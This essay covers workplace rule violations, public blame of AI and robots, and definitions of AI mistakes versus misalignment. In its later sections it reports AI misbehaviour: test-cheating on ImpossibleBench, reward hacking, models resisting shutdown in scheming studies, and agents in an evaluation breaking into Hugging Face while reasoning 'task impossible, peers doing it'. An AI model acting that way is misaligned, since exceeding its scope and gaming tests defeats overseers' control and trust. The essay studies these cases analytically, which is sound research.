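One kind of rule-breaking can turn into another. A worker who improvises because a tool is missing may find the improvised method easier and keep using it after the tool comes back.

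Routine violations also do not always fit the definition of a violation as a deliberate departure from a rule. Hudson and colleagues observe that they can become automatic. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a study of community pharmacies, points out that people may even break a rule unknowingly by doing what everyone around them does. A newcomer who has never heard of the rule is not committing a violation in Reason's sense, even if a more experienced colleague knowingly does exactly the same thing.

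### Why procedures don't fit the work

Companies often amend a procedure after an accident to forbid whatever seems to have contributed to it. James Reason argues that the range of permitted actions therefore shrinks over the years, while the actions needed to finish the job may stay the same, until some jobs can't be done without breaking a rule.

British Rail's rule book forbade shunters to stand between wagons while a locomotive was pushing them together. But some couplings were too short to connect unless the wagons were pressed together hard enough to squeeze their buffers. The only immediate way to join those wagons was to stand where the rule forbade it, and every year some shunters died between the buffers. Longer couplings would have removed this reason for breaking the rule. Dropping the rule would not have solved the problem, because the danger was real.

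Standing between the wagons kills a shunter only if something else goes wrong, such as a stumble or a misunderstanding with the driver. Hudson and colleagues summarize this as "Violation + Error = Death/Doom/Disaster". They add that people who break a rule nearly always assume that everyone else is following the rules.

Aircraft maintenance may have the same problem on a larger scale. Dekker's *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist* cites research by McDonald and colleagues for the claim that mechanics can't complete a third of maintenance jobs if they follow the formal procedures. Almost all mechanics use unofficial documents instead. However, asking mechanics how they work gives better evidence that they don't follow the procedures than that they can't, which is a stronger claim.

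People can also cause harm by following a procedure. Hudson and colleagues give the example of an instruction to "open and close the valve". The writer wanted a quick check that the valve worked and expected it to end up open again, but workers who followed the instruction literally left it closed. According to Reason, nearly 70 per cent of all human performance problems in the nuclear industry came from bad procedures, including ones that people could not find or understand.

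The worst example is the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988. The emergency procedure required workers to gather in the galley, which was in the path of a fireball. Most of those who obeyed died. A group of divers ignored the instruction, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat.

Strict compliance can also stop the work. When British train crews wanted to put pressure on management without striking, they worked to rule, for example by taking every break they were entitled to but usually skipped. By the end of the day, trains were late and scattered across the country. This endangered nobody, but it showed that the railway could keep to its timetable only if crews regularly gave up some of their breaks.

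### What field studies have found

Lawton's *Not Working to Rule* (1998) listed the rules that British railway shunters broke and grouped the violations by possible reasons, such as time pressure and a heavy workload. Lawton traced the violations to the organization, working conditions, group norms and differences between individuals. *Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting* drew on observations of and interviews with 23 consultant anaesthetists, and similarly concluded that whether they broke a rule depended on the rule, the doctor and the situation. That conclusion is plausible but rules out few explanations.

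Reason reports a larger survey, of 4,000 people at a petrochemical plant in north-west England. About 80 per cent used the written procedures for jobs critical to safety or quality, but only 30 per cent did so when solving problems and 10 per cent during maintenance. Many relied on "black books", private notes on how to do each job that work groups guarded and passed on to new members. Some 56 per cent of operators and 51 per cent of managers used such informal procedures, so at least half of the managers must have known that not everyone followed the written ones.

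Hudson and colleagues asked 182 operators and supervisors on North Sea installations about their work. Four factors accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in how much people broke rules:

- whether they expected to have to bend the rules to get the work done
- whether they felt skilled enough to manage without the procedures
- whether they saw opportunities for shortcuts
- how badly the work was planned

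A rival model, in which people break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them, accounted for only 20 per cent. Adding it to the four factors raised the total to just 67 per cent.

The 64 per cent is less impressive than it looks because people who often break rules will naturally expect to break them again, so the first factor partly measures the behaviour it is meant to predict. Punishment may also have an effect that the result doesn't show. If all the workers faced much the same supervision and penalties, differences in these could explain little of the variation between them. Hudson and colleagues similarly say that Shell's companies had already dealt with this side of the problem and would gain little from further effort.

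In a separate survey, Hudson and colleagues sorted offshore workers by whether they had recently broken rules and whether doing so bothered them. They called people who disliked breaking rules sheep and people who didn't mind it wolves. The largest group, 33.8 per cent, were "wolves in sheep's clothing", who hadn't recently broken the rules but would have no great difficulty doing so. Only 22.5 per cent hadn't broken the rules and disliked the idea. The paper doesn't give the number of respondents, but all its percentages match a sample of 71. A sample that small is weak evidence about the whole industry, though the paper uses it to conclude that wolves are the majority there.

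In a survey of 1,656 drivers that Hudson and colleagues cite, those who reported more violations were more likely to have accidents, even after the researchers allowed for age, gender and how much people drove. Reported errors and lapses did not predict accidents. The link between violations and accidents doesn't prove that one caused the other, because drivers who speed may take other risks too.

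Researchers know much less about whether nurses' workarounds hurt patients. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 58 studies, half of them from the United States. Nurses used workarounds alone and together, and their reasons included group norms, loyalty to colleagues and a wish to appear competent. But only 17 of the studies defined "workaround", and few measured how workarounds affected care. The review did not grade the studies by quality.

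Most of these figures also depend on people admitting that they break rules, which the Australian nurses were not always willing to do.

 

*Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* reports that two highly regarded paediatric hospitals had similar levels of self-reported violations in giving medicines, with more in emergencies than in routine work. This similarity suggests that neither hospital was an unusually bad workplace, but staff at both may have left the same kinds of violations unreported.

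### How departures become normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how NASA came to accept a dangerous fault in the space shuttle. Rubber seals in the booster rockets were coming back damaged, which the designers had not expected. Engineers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable, and saw the next shuttle return safely. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. On the cold morning of 28 January 1986, a seal failed and all seven people on board *Challenger* died.

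It was the shuttle's 25th mission. If the true risk of disaster had been 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38 per cent (0.96²⁴), so the safe returns were weak evidence that the seals were safe.

Vaughan found that NASA's staff mostly followed their own rules but changed how much damage they considered acceptable. Other writers use her phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe rule-breaking. Banja (2010), in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, applies it to violations of recognized medical standards and argues that even flagrant violations can persist for years once staff get used to them.

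Scott Snook, a US Army officer, described a related process in *Friendly Fire* (2000). In 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Written orders said that fighters should sweep the area before other aircraft entered, but the helicopter crews had got used to going in earlier. The fighter pilots still expected to be first. Snook calls this gradual separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift". Each group's habits worked well until the group encountered another that was relying on the original rules. Dekker quotes Snook's conclusion that the shootdown came from "normal people, behaving normally in normal organizations".

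Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues (2006), in *Violations and migrations in health care*, describe how a whole workplace can drift away from its rules. People break rules because they are under pressure to get more done and because shortcuts are convenient, and their managers tolerate it. The workplace may then stay at that level of rule-breaking, move back towards the rules, or drift further until somebody gets hurt. Amalberti and colleagues think violations can't be eliminated, so they recommend managing them by relaxing some constraints, having coworkers monitor one another, and restraining the few dangerous individuals.

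They also point out that many violations can be a sign of high safety, because people can only break rules that exist. A hospital that adds ten checks will probably record more violations than one that adds none, even if its patients are safer.

Visible disorder might help violations spread, much as broken windows are said to encourage crime in a neighbourhood. In *'Broken hospital windows'*, Churruca, Ellis and Braithwaite (2018) consider whether this happens in hospitals and conclude that the question still needs study.

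### Failing to adapt, and adapting badly

Dekker's *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003) describes the dilemma this creates for workers. When someone gets hurt, investigators can criticize them for failing to adapt if they kept to a procedure that didn't suit the situation, or for breaking the rules if they departed from it without knowing enough. If the fireball on Piper Alpha had missed the galley and the divers had drowned, an inquiry might well have blamed the divers for ignoring the emergency procedure.

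Reason proposes that such a decision is correct if the person perceived the danger accurately, regardless of the outcome. By this standard, the divers made a good choice if they saw that the fire threatened the galley, but were merely lucky if they panicked. Reason doesn't apply the standard consistently, though. When no rule covers a situation, he classifies an improvisation as correct if it led to "a good or acceptable outcome", which introduces outcome bias.

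### Breaking a rule for personal gain

Dekker objects that anyone who calls an act a "violation" has already sided with the rule against the worker. The objection is reasonable for the shunters, who had no permitted way to join the wagons, but much weaker for optimizing violations. Suppose the ship's officer knows the minimum passing distance, has plenty of room to keep it, and goes closer only to impress the crew. He isn't adapting to anything, and he has chosen to break a rule he knows, whether or not the ships collide and no matter who investigates.

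Dekker assumes that people do what makes sense to them, given what they know and their situation. He suggests that sabotage or psychiatric disorder may explain an action that would not have made sense to similar people in the same position. The officer is neither a saboteur nor mentally ill. Showing off made sense to him, and might to other officers of his age. Nearly everything people do on purpose, including selfish things, makes sense to them in this way, so we can't use the principle to judge whether he had a good reason.

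Investigators should still ask why he broke the rule, even though it was a violation whatever the reason. Hudson and colleagues find that optimizing violations are more common in monotonous jobs and where people consider the rules too strict or out of date. The shipping company might prevent more collisions by making watches less tedious than by dismissing him.

Optimizing violations are harder to identify. Someone who drives too fast between two sites may enjoy the speed, get home earlier and save the employer money on the same trip. Gill's *Rule Breaking in Organizations* finds that research tends to assume a single fixed type of motive, either self-interested or meant to help others, and recommends more attention to mixed motives. An investigator who calls the driver selfish is choosing which motive to emphasize, but the driver knowingly broke the speed limit whatever the motive.

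Just culture policies often treat people as culpable if they knowingly broke a rule. EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023) defines just culture as not tolerating "wilful violations", and in the same magazine Romania's air navigation service says that people should be accountable if they "knowingly violate safety procedures". Taken literally, these policies would also apply to a mechanic who breaks a rule because the job can't be finished otherwise. Knowingly breaking a rule is too common to show, by itself, who deserves punishment. An organization also has to ask whether the person could have done the job within the rules, and what they stood to gain by breaking them.

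### When rules should bind

Researchers disagree about whether breaking safety rules is "a dangerous disorder or a reasonable way of getting by", as Busby and Iszatt-White put it in *Rationalizing Violation*. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, find a similar division in the literature since 1986. On one view, experts write the rules in advance, managers impose them, and violations are bad behaviour to suppress. On the other, skilled workers develop and adapt the rules, and competence is largely knowing how to adapt them.

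Imposing rules from above works for novices, who don't yet know enough to improvise, and for a few "golden rules" that nobody may break. Leaving more to the workers suits experts who face varied situations. The drawback, according to *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, is that an outsider may be unable to tell whether people are departing from a rule because they know better or because they distrust rules.

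In a companion paper, Hale and Borys try to combine the two views by making monitoring and adapting rules a central part of managing them. Frequent violations would then be a reason to examine the rule as well as the people. This approach also suggests a condition for golden rules. A railway can fairly forbid shunters ever to stand between moving wagons only if it also gives them couplings they can attach from a safe position or lets them refuse the job.

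### Written rules for AI models

AI developers also write down how they want their models to behave, for example in OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents are work as imagined, because developers can't foresee every task, tool and permission a model will encounter. In the 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules but keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, which resembles the combination of expert discretion and golden rules.

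An agent can be in the shunters' position if its task can't be done within the rules, as in *ImpossibleBench*. GPT-5 cheated far less there when the prompt allowed it to finish by reporting the faulty test.

Reason warns that successful violations are habit-forming, because each success makes another violation more likely. Reinforcement learning has the same effect on reward hacking, which can become a model's normal way of working. As with the pharmacy staff, we would still have to find out whether the model realized it was breaking a rule.

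## How people assign blame and intent to robots and AI systems

Many people who hear that an AI agent has deleted a company's records will have an opinion about who is to blame, even though most will never find out whether the agent realized what it was doing. Psychologists study such opinions by asking people to read a short story in which something goes wrong and rate what happened. One group reads a version with a human, and another reads the same story with a machine. These experiments build on older research into how people blame each other.

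### How people blame each other

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) describe blame as the result of a series of questions. An observer notices that something has violated a norm and asks whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, the observer may be angry or sad but has no one to blame. If somebody did, the observer asks whether it was intentional. Blame for an intentional act depends on the person's reasons, while blame for an unintentional one depends on whether they should and could have prevented it. George chose the unapproved tool, so his manager should consider his reasons, including the hour's wait for the right one. Garzón didn't mean to speed into the curve, so blame depends on whether he should and could have kept track of where he was.

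Malle and colleagues distinguish blaming a person from judging an act wrong. People can call an act wrong without explaining why, but anyone who says someone deserves blame has to be ready to give grounds, such as what that person knew. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later summary of the theory, explains that communities set standards of evidence for blame because blaming can harm everyone involved.

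Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, is more pessimistic about how people apply these criteria. Alicke argues that we consider whether someone chose their action, whether it caused the harm, and whether they wanted and foresaw the harm, but that we also react immediately to the harm and the people involved. If the reaction is negative, we tend to engage in what Alicke calls "blame validation": we exaggerate how much control the person had, accept weaker evidence against them, or look for facts that support blaming them.

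In one experiment in *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), people judged what caused a speeding driver's accident. They named the driver as the main cause more often when he was speeding to hide a vial of cocaine than when he was speeding to hide an anniversary present for his parents. His motive may affect what we think of him, but it doesn't change how much his speed contributed to the accident.

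Judgments of intention can similarly depend on whether a side effect is good or bad. For *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) approached 78 people in a Manhattan park with a story about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and goes ahead, and the environment suffers. Of the people who heard this version, 82 per cent said that he had harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme instead helped the environment and the chairman cared just as little, only 23 per cent said that he had helped it intentionally. In a second experiment, 42 people judged a lieutenant who sends soldiers into or out of the line of fire, and 77 per cent called the bad side effect intentional, compared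 with 30 per cent for the good one. This difference became known as the Knobe effect.

Knobe suggested that people see more intention in bad side effects because they are readier to blame than to praise. Across the two experiments, participants rated blame at an average of 4.8 out of 6, but praise at only 1.4. Seeing more intention in bad side effects may also be more reasonable than it looks, because someone who goes ahead despite a known harm has to override a good reason to stop, and someone who accepts a benefit does not.

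On either explanation, "intentional" is a risky word for an AI agent that deletes records while finishing a task. People may accept the word more readily just because the deletion was bad. It is safer to ask what the agent knew, since the chairman knew about the side effect in both versions.

### Robots in moral dilemmas

Malle and colleagues published an early comparison of blame for humans and robots in 2015. In their story, a runaway train will kill the four miners on board unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Either a repairman or a repair robot is at the switch. Across two online experiments with 316 people, participants expected the robot to divert the train more than they expected the repairman to, and they blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing.

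This result may not be very robust. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 200 people and the same questions, and found only a slight, statistically insignificant difference in the same direction. The effect was stronger when the miner on the side track was a relative of whoever stood at the switch. But a family tie gives a man a reason to hesitate that a robot wouldn't have, so this version may measure something else.

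*AI in the Sky* describes a similar experiment about a missile strike. More than 80 per cent of participants said the missile should be launched, whether the decision fell to a human drone pilot or to one of two artificial agents. But they blamed humans and machines differently depending on what each decided. The paper attributes this to people less readily seeing a machine as part of a social structure that could justify its decision. A pilot, for example, can point to orders from a commander. People may therefore hold a robot to the same rule as a person but accept fewer justifications for its decision.

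### When the driver and the car both fail

Self-driving cars allow a more realistic comparison, because a human and a machine can share the driving. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) reports five studies about cars with a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first. Each driver could be a human or a machine, and a pedestrian died in every story.

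When the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved, respondents put most of the blame on the second driver. In the first study, making the error added 64 points of blame on a 100-point scale, with no reliable difference between human and machine drivers.

In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both were at fault. Here people blamed the human more than the machine, but the size of the gap varied greatly:

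| Study | Respondents | What they read | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A short story | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | A short story | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A short story in which either choice kills someone | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | A realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

The gap seems to come from people going easier on a machine when there is a human to blame. In the first study, a machine that was the main driver scored 57 points when a human monitored it and 68 when another machine did, though it had done the same thing in both cases. People rated each driver on a separate scale, so they could rate one higher without rating the other lower.

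In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) found that people rated the human and the machine as equally competent, which suggests that people don't expect less of machines.

These results fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Awad and Levine conclude that juries would go too easy on manufacturers and that lawmakers may need to set safety standards instead. This would be a serious concern if the gap were 17 points, but the best estimate for the American public is 2.6 points, from the fifth study (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.9 to 4.3). Awad and Levine stress that 33 of the 40 demographic groups in that study blamed the human more. This shows that the effect is widespread, but not that it is large enough to change many verdicts.

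By contrast, Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). The paper suggests that which driver people blame more depends on what is being compared. Awad and Levine's main finding is about two drivers who share a car, so it doesn't show how people would compare a fully automated car with an ordinary driver.

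### Intention, knowledge and outcome

Hidalgo and colleagues looked for a general pattern in dozens of scenarios, from car accidents to biased hiring and disrespect for a national flag. They randomly assigned 5,904 people in the United States to read about either a human or a machine, and concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

The evidence for this comes from a statistical model. It predicts how wrong people consider an action (W) from how harmful (H) and how intentional (I) they consider it. All three ratings run from 0 to 1. Leaving out the constant, the simpler version of the model gives:

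Machines: W = 0.345H − 0.168I + 0.303HI

Humans: W = 0.182H − 0.163I + 0.513HI

When an action is unintended (I = 0), going from no harm to the greatest harm adds 0.345 to its judged wrongness if a machine did it, but only 0.182 if a human did. People are therefore more willing to forgive a human than a machine for a harmful accident. When harm is greatest (H = 1), going from no intention to full intention adds 0.350 for a human (0.513 − 0.163) and 0.135 for a machine (0.303 − 0.168), so intention matters more than twice as much when people judge a human.

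The slogan about intentions and outcomes exaggerates this difference. People judge both humans and machines largely by the harm, though they make more allowance for a human's intentions than for a machine's. Harm alone explains more than 40 per cent of the variation in how wrong people consider an action, whether a human or a machine did it. Adding intention and its interaction with harm raises the figure to only 48 per cent for humans and 43 per cent for machines.

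The model also has a weakness that Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge. They varied only whether the story was about a human or a machine, and that can change how harmful or intentional people think the action was. They call treating these ratings as inputs a "heroic assumption". If Alicke is right about blame validation, people may also rate an action as more harmful because they have already decided it was wrong.

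*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) avoided this problem by telling participants what the actor knew. Each of the 513 American participants read one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. The versions varied whether Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions", whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether the pollution harmed anyone. Either a dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody suffered.

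Knowledge affected blame far more than any other factor. It accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 4 per cent for the type of actor and almost nothing for the outcome. People considered it wrong to pollute the water only if Jarvis did so knowingly, whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. They blamed the robot somewhat less than the human employee in most versions of the scenario.

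Stuart and Kneer's experiment fits badly with the claim that people judge machines by outcomes. The two projects differ, however, because Hidalgo and colleagues asked about intention in many situations, while Stuart and Kneer varied knowledge in only one. Stuart and Kneer's experiment is more relevant to telling AI mistakes from misalignment, because that distinction depends on what the system realized. Their participants gave most weight to what the agent knew, which is almost the same thing, and did so for a robot much as they did for a person.

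People also seemed to mean it literally when they said the robot "knew". When they could choose the more cautious "knew" in quotation marks or "had information", they were no more inclined to do so for the robot than for the employee, contrary to what Stuart and Kneer had expected. The description of the robot may have encouraged this, because it gave the robot a human name, the pronoun "he" and the power to make its own decisions. Stuart and Kneer accept that participants may have imagined a very advanced, human-like machine.

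People blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when it did no damage, which is the reverse of the usual outcome bias. Stuart and Kneer suspect that once somebody is hurt, people start looking for a human who is really responsible. They also worry that an AI system that learned from such blame would learn to prefer riskier actions. But there were only about 43 people per version, and the difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone builds a theory on it.

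### Whether blaming the AI protects the people behind it

Some recent experiments suggest that people don't have a fixed amount of blame to hand out, so blaming an AI system need not spare its maker or user. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding a developer to a story about a user and an AI system led people to rate the user as less responsible but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. People judged the developer about equally whether it had ignored its evaluation results for profit or had never carried out any evaluations.

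The paper concludes that adding a human to the story changes only how people judge the other humans. That may be too general, because Awad and Levine found that people blamed a machine less when it shared the driving with a human. A co-driver who could have braked may reduce the blame on the machine even if a distant developer does not.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* mentions another experiment, based on real AI failures that had made the news. When the story described a moral violation, people judged the AI's conduct more harshly, but not that of the organization, programmers or users behind it. People can therefore judge a machine more harshly without judging the humans behind it any differently. Hidalgo and colleagues found that delegating work to an AI system tends to move responsibility up the chain of command, so a manager who gives a task to a machine instead of an employee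 may bear more responsibility for it.

Ratings like these don't show who would have to pay. A court can order a company or a person to pay damages, but an AI system has no money. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* compares how mock jurors divide the fault when the AI can receive a share and when it can't. Suppose they give 40 per cent to the AI, 30 per cent to the developer, 20 per cent to the user and 10 per cent to the victim. If removing the AI changed nothing else, its share would be spread in proportion, giving the developer 50 per cent, the user 33 and the victim 17. If the developer got much less than 50 per cent, jurors would not have returned to it all the blame that its AI had drawn away, and the victim might have to bear part of the cost.

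*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI systems as human-like, warns that companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". It also warns that people could demand the deletion of a "rogue" chatbot and forget about the humans in control of it. Both are plausible, but the overview argues for them without measuring how often either happens. Companies also don't always want to blame their AI, as when Amazon, which sells Kiro, blamed the user.

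### Apologies and displayed reasoning

Chatbots often apologize when a user points out an error, which might make them seem more responsible than ordinary software. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked people to compare a rote chatbot apology, an empathic one and one that explained the error. Many participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company instead of treating the chatbot as a single culprit. They often preferred an empathic or explanatory apology because it matched their view of who was accountable.

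This shows which apologies people like, but not whether an apology reduces blame or shifts it to someone else. The paper raises the question of what would happen if the chatbot blamed its code or the programmer who wrote it. A company could easily test this on its own customers, and would have an obvious interest in whichever wording made them blame the company least.

Research on displayed reasoning has mostly measured trust. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes an experiment by Palod and colleagues, who showed people a model's answers with or without the reasoning that came before them. Participants couldn't check the answers, and seeing the reasoning or a summary of it made them trust the answers more, whether or not the answers were correct.

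*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people flawed reasoning from a model. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, and those who agreed were less likely to notice the errors. When the model left out a step, some assumed the step was too obvious to mention.

Something similar might happen with blame, though these experiments didn't test it. Under Malle's theory, a good reason reduces blame for an intentional act, so a sensible-sounding chain of thought could lead people to blame an agent less for a harmful act. A sentence such as "the user probably doesn't want this" could increase blame, because readers may take it as proof that the agent knew the user would probably object. The participants were uncritical of conclusions they agreed with, and readers who have already decided that an agent is misaligned may be just as uncritical of reasoning that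 seems to confirm it. Researchers could test this by describing the same harmful action to everyone and varying only the reasoning they see.

### What the ratings can and can't settle

Most of these experiments ask members of the public to judge an invented event described in a few sentences. Awad and Levine point out that real accidents come with upsetting details, and that commentators and community leaders also influence opinion. They think these differences matter less when people judge others' conduct than when they predict their own, which seems right. They also wonder whether people will still judge machines less harshly once machines are more familiar. Their data are from 2017 onwards, before most people had used a chatbot, so the answer may already have changed.

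The choice of participants can matter as much as the choice of story. Awad and Levine used the same design in their fourth and fifth studies, but the gap fell from 10.7 points to 2.6 in the representative sample. Nearly all the participants whose nationality is known were American, and Hidalgo and colleagues warn against applying their results to other cultures. Studies also disagree partly because they ask different questions. Someone can think a robot's action was wrong without thinking the robot deserves blame, and someone who blames a robot may mean the company that made it. Awad and Levine found that people blamed the car and its manufacturer to a similar degree, which is consistent with people meaning the manufacturer when they blame the car. They add that people sometimes use "blame" for mere causes, as when we blame a forest fire for driving residents from their homes.

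Even perfectly consistent ratings would not show that a label is correct. Knobe says that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal", and people could call a side effect intentional when it wasn't. Stuart and Kneer likewise accept that people may be mistaken to blame machines at all, but they study such blame because a widespread mistake can acquire moral and legal significance. These studies are therefore useful to a company that wants to know how the public will react to an incident, but the company can't use them to determine whether its agent made a mistake or was misaligned. Stuart and Kneer's participants were told that Jarvis knew about the pollution, whereas someone investigating a real incident has to find out what the agent knew.

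## Defining AI mistakes and misalignment without using the outcome

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the AI system knew. A system is misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and it makes a mistake if it did not know that its outputs would lead to harm the developer did not intend. In the paper's example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut. If the agent had known about the line and overloaded it anyway, the power cut would have been the same but the system would have been misaligned. Applying this distinction requires deciding what it means for a program to know something before trying to find out what an agent knew.

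Shah and colleagues group risks by what would prevent them. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones. A misaligned system might get around the safeguards, so they recommend treating it as an adversary.

"Knowingly" has the same role here as in the definition of a violation, so Dekker's questions about intent apply to it first. If there were no fact about what a system knew, a developer could choose the label it preferred after each incident.

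Shah and colleagues also use "know" much more broadly than most people do. In their longer definition, a system is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, even if it couldn't put it into words. They count a lending program as misaligned if it rejects more applicants from minority groups because part of it responds to group membership. They also count a stock-trading system as misaligned if training rewards it for undetected fraud and it comes to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate. They call the harm a mistake if the reason is extrinsic, meaning that it lies in the surroundings, as when a system makes a joke about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral.

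The broad definition is useful to a developer, who has to correct the training in both of the misaligned examples. But it weakens the comparison with violations, because a bank clerk with an unconscious prejudice isn't knowingly defying the bank. Under the narrow definition, the lending program is making AI mistakes unless it also recognizes that its developer would object. A developer who reports "misalignment" should therefore say which definition it is using.

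Both versions of the definition also mention harm, so they still depend partly on the outcome. A system that knowingly disobeyed its developer but did no damage would not meet either. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a blog post about investigating models, avoids this by asking only whether the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead. An AI mistake still requires harm, so the outcome affects whether an error gets a label, but not which one.

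### Fixing the intention beforehand

A definition that leaves out harm can still depend on the outcome, because people can reconstruct the intention after the event. Hardly anyone intends a disaster, so afterwards people can call almost anything that contributed to it unintended. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that misalignment then becomes a catch-all explanation for failure instead of a property we can test for.

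Großmann imagines that an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If Transformers later caused severe harm, someone judging by consequences could call the system misaligned, even though it had done what people wanted at the time. Großmann compares this to hindsight in negligence cases, citing Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment. He recommends judging a system against intentions or other targets that people fixed in advance.

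That is good advice, but users state only a small part of what they want. A company whose agent deletes its customer records may never have told the agent to keep them. The deletion would not go against the company's intent if only written instructions counted. But counting whatever the company said afterwards would let it fault the agent for anything the agent did.

Investigators could instead show people the record only up to the moment before the deletion and ask what the company would have wanted. A transcript makes this easy. Nearly everyone would presumably answer that the company wanted to keep its customer records. But they might disagree about whether an agent asked to tidy up a project could delete old drafts. In that case, the agent could hardly have known that it was defying anyone, and at most we could criticize it for not asking.

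The standard also has to specify whose wishes come first. An agent that refuses to help a user build a weapon is knowingly acting against that user's intent, but it is doing what its developer wants.

Großmann thinks the problem goes deeper, because people disagree about values and change their minds, partly under the influence of AI systems. If an assistant gradually persuades its users to give it more freedom, their later approval is poor evidence that it did what they originally wanted. This is a strong objection to claims that a system is aligned with "human values", but it matters much less to an investigator who only needs to find out whether an agent knew that a company would object to a particular deletion. Großmann also accepts that people can specify a target explicitly for narrow tasks, for example by restricting an agent to approved actions.

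Sometimes an agent refers to the standard in its own reasoning before anyone knows the outcome. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann quotes one of them: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." It concluded that the agents should continue. If this reasoning reflects what drove the agent, it was misaligned in the narrow sense, whatever damage the attack did. Its two reasons for continuing don't make the attack an AI mistake, though they are also common among people who break rules at work. The shunters couldn't do their job without breaking the rules, and the nurses who scanned barcodes from a sheet of paper were doing what their colleagues did.

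### Whether a model can know or want anything

Some researchers doubt that words like "know" and "intend" describe language models at all. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, which became famous as evidence that she could form new expressions. The psychologist Herb Terrace later studied recordings of sessions with his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

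Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the research on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. In one study of models cheating at chess, the researchers' definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also have been playing badly. In other studies, researchers tell a model both to finish a task at all costs and to let itself be shut down, and report that it sometimes resists shutdown. A model might waver in the same way, without causing alarm, if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better.

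They also compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage is little evidence of how the actor behaves at home. They leave open whether models can scheme and accept that mental terms are sometimes reasonable, but they want researchers to justify using them. To call a model deceptive, for example, researchers should show that it represented the facts accurately while giving somebody false information.

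Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why this is hard to show. We can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, we may be unsure about both its beliefs and its goals. Its beliefs also depend heavily on the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying. In less plausible scenarios, such as guarding secret documents under the White House, Gemini almost always returned to its real identity when told to stop role-playing.

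Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they solve this by saying that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* similarly defines a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations.

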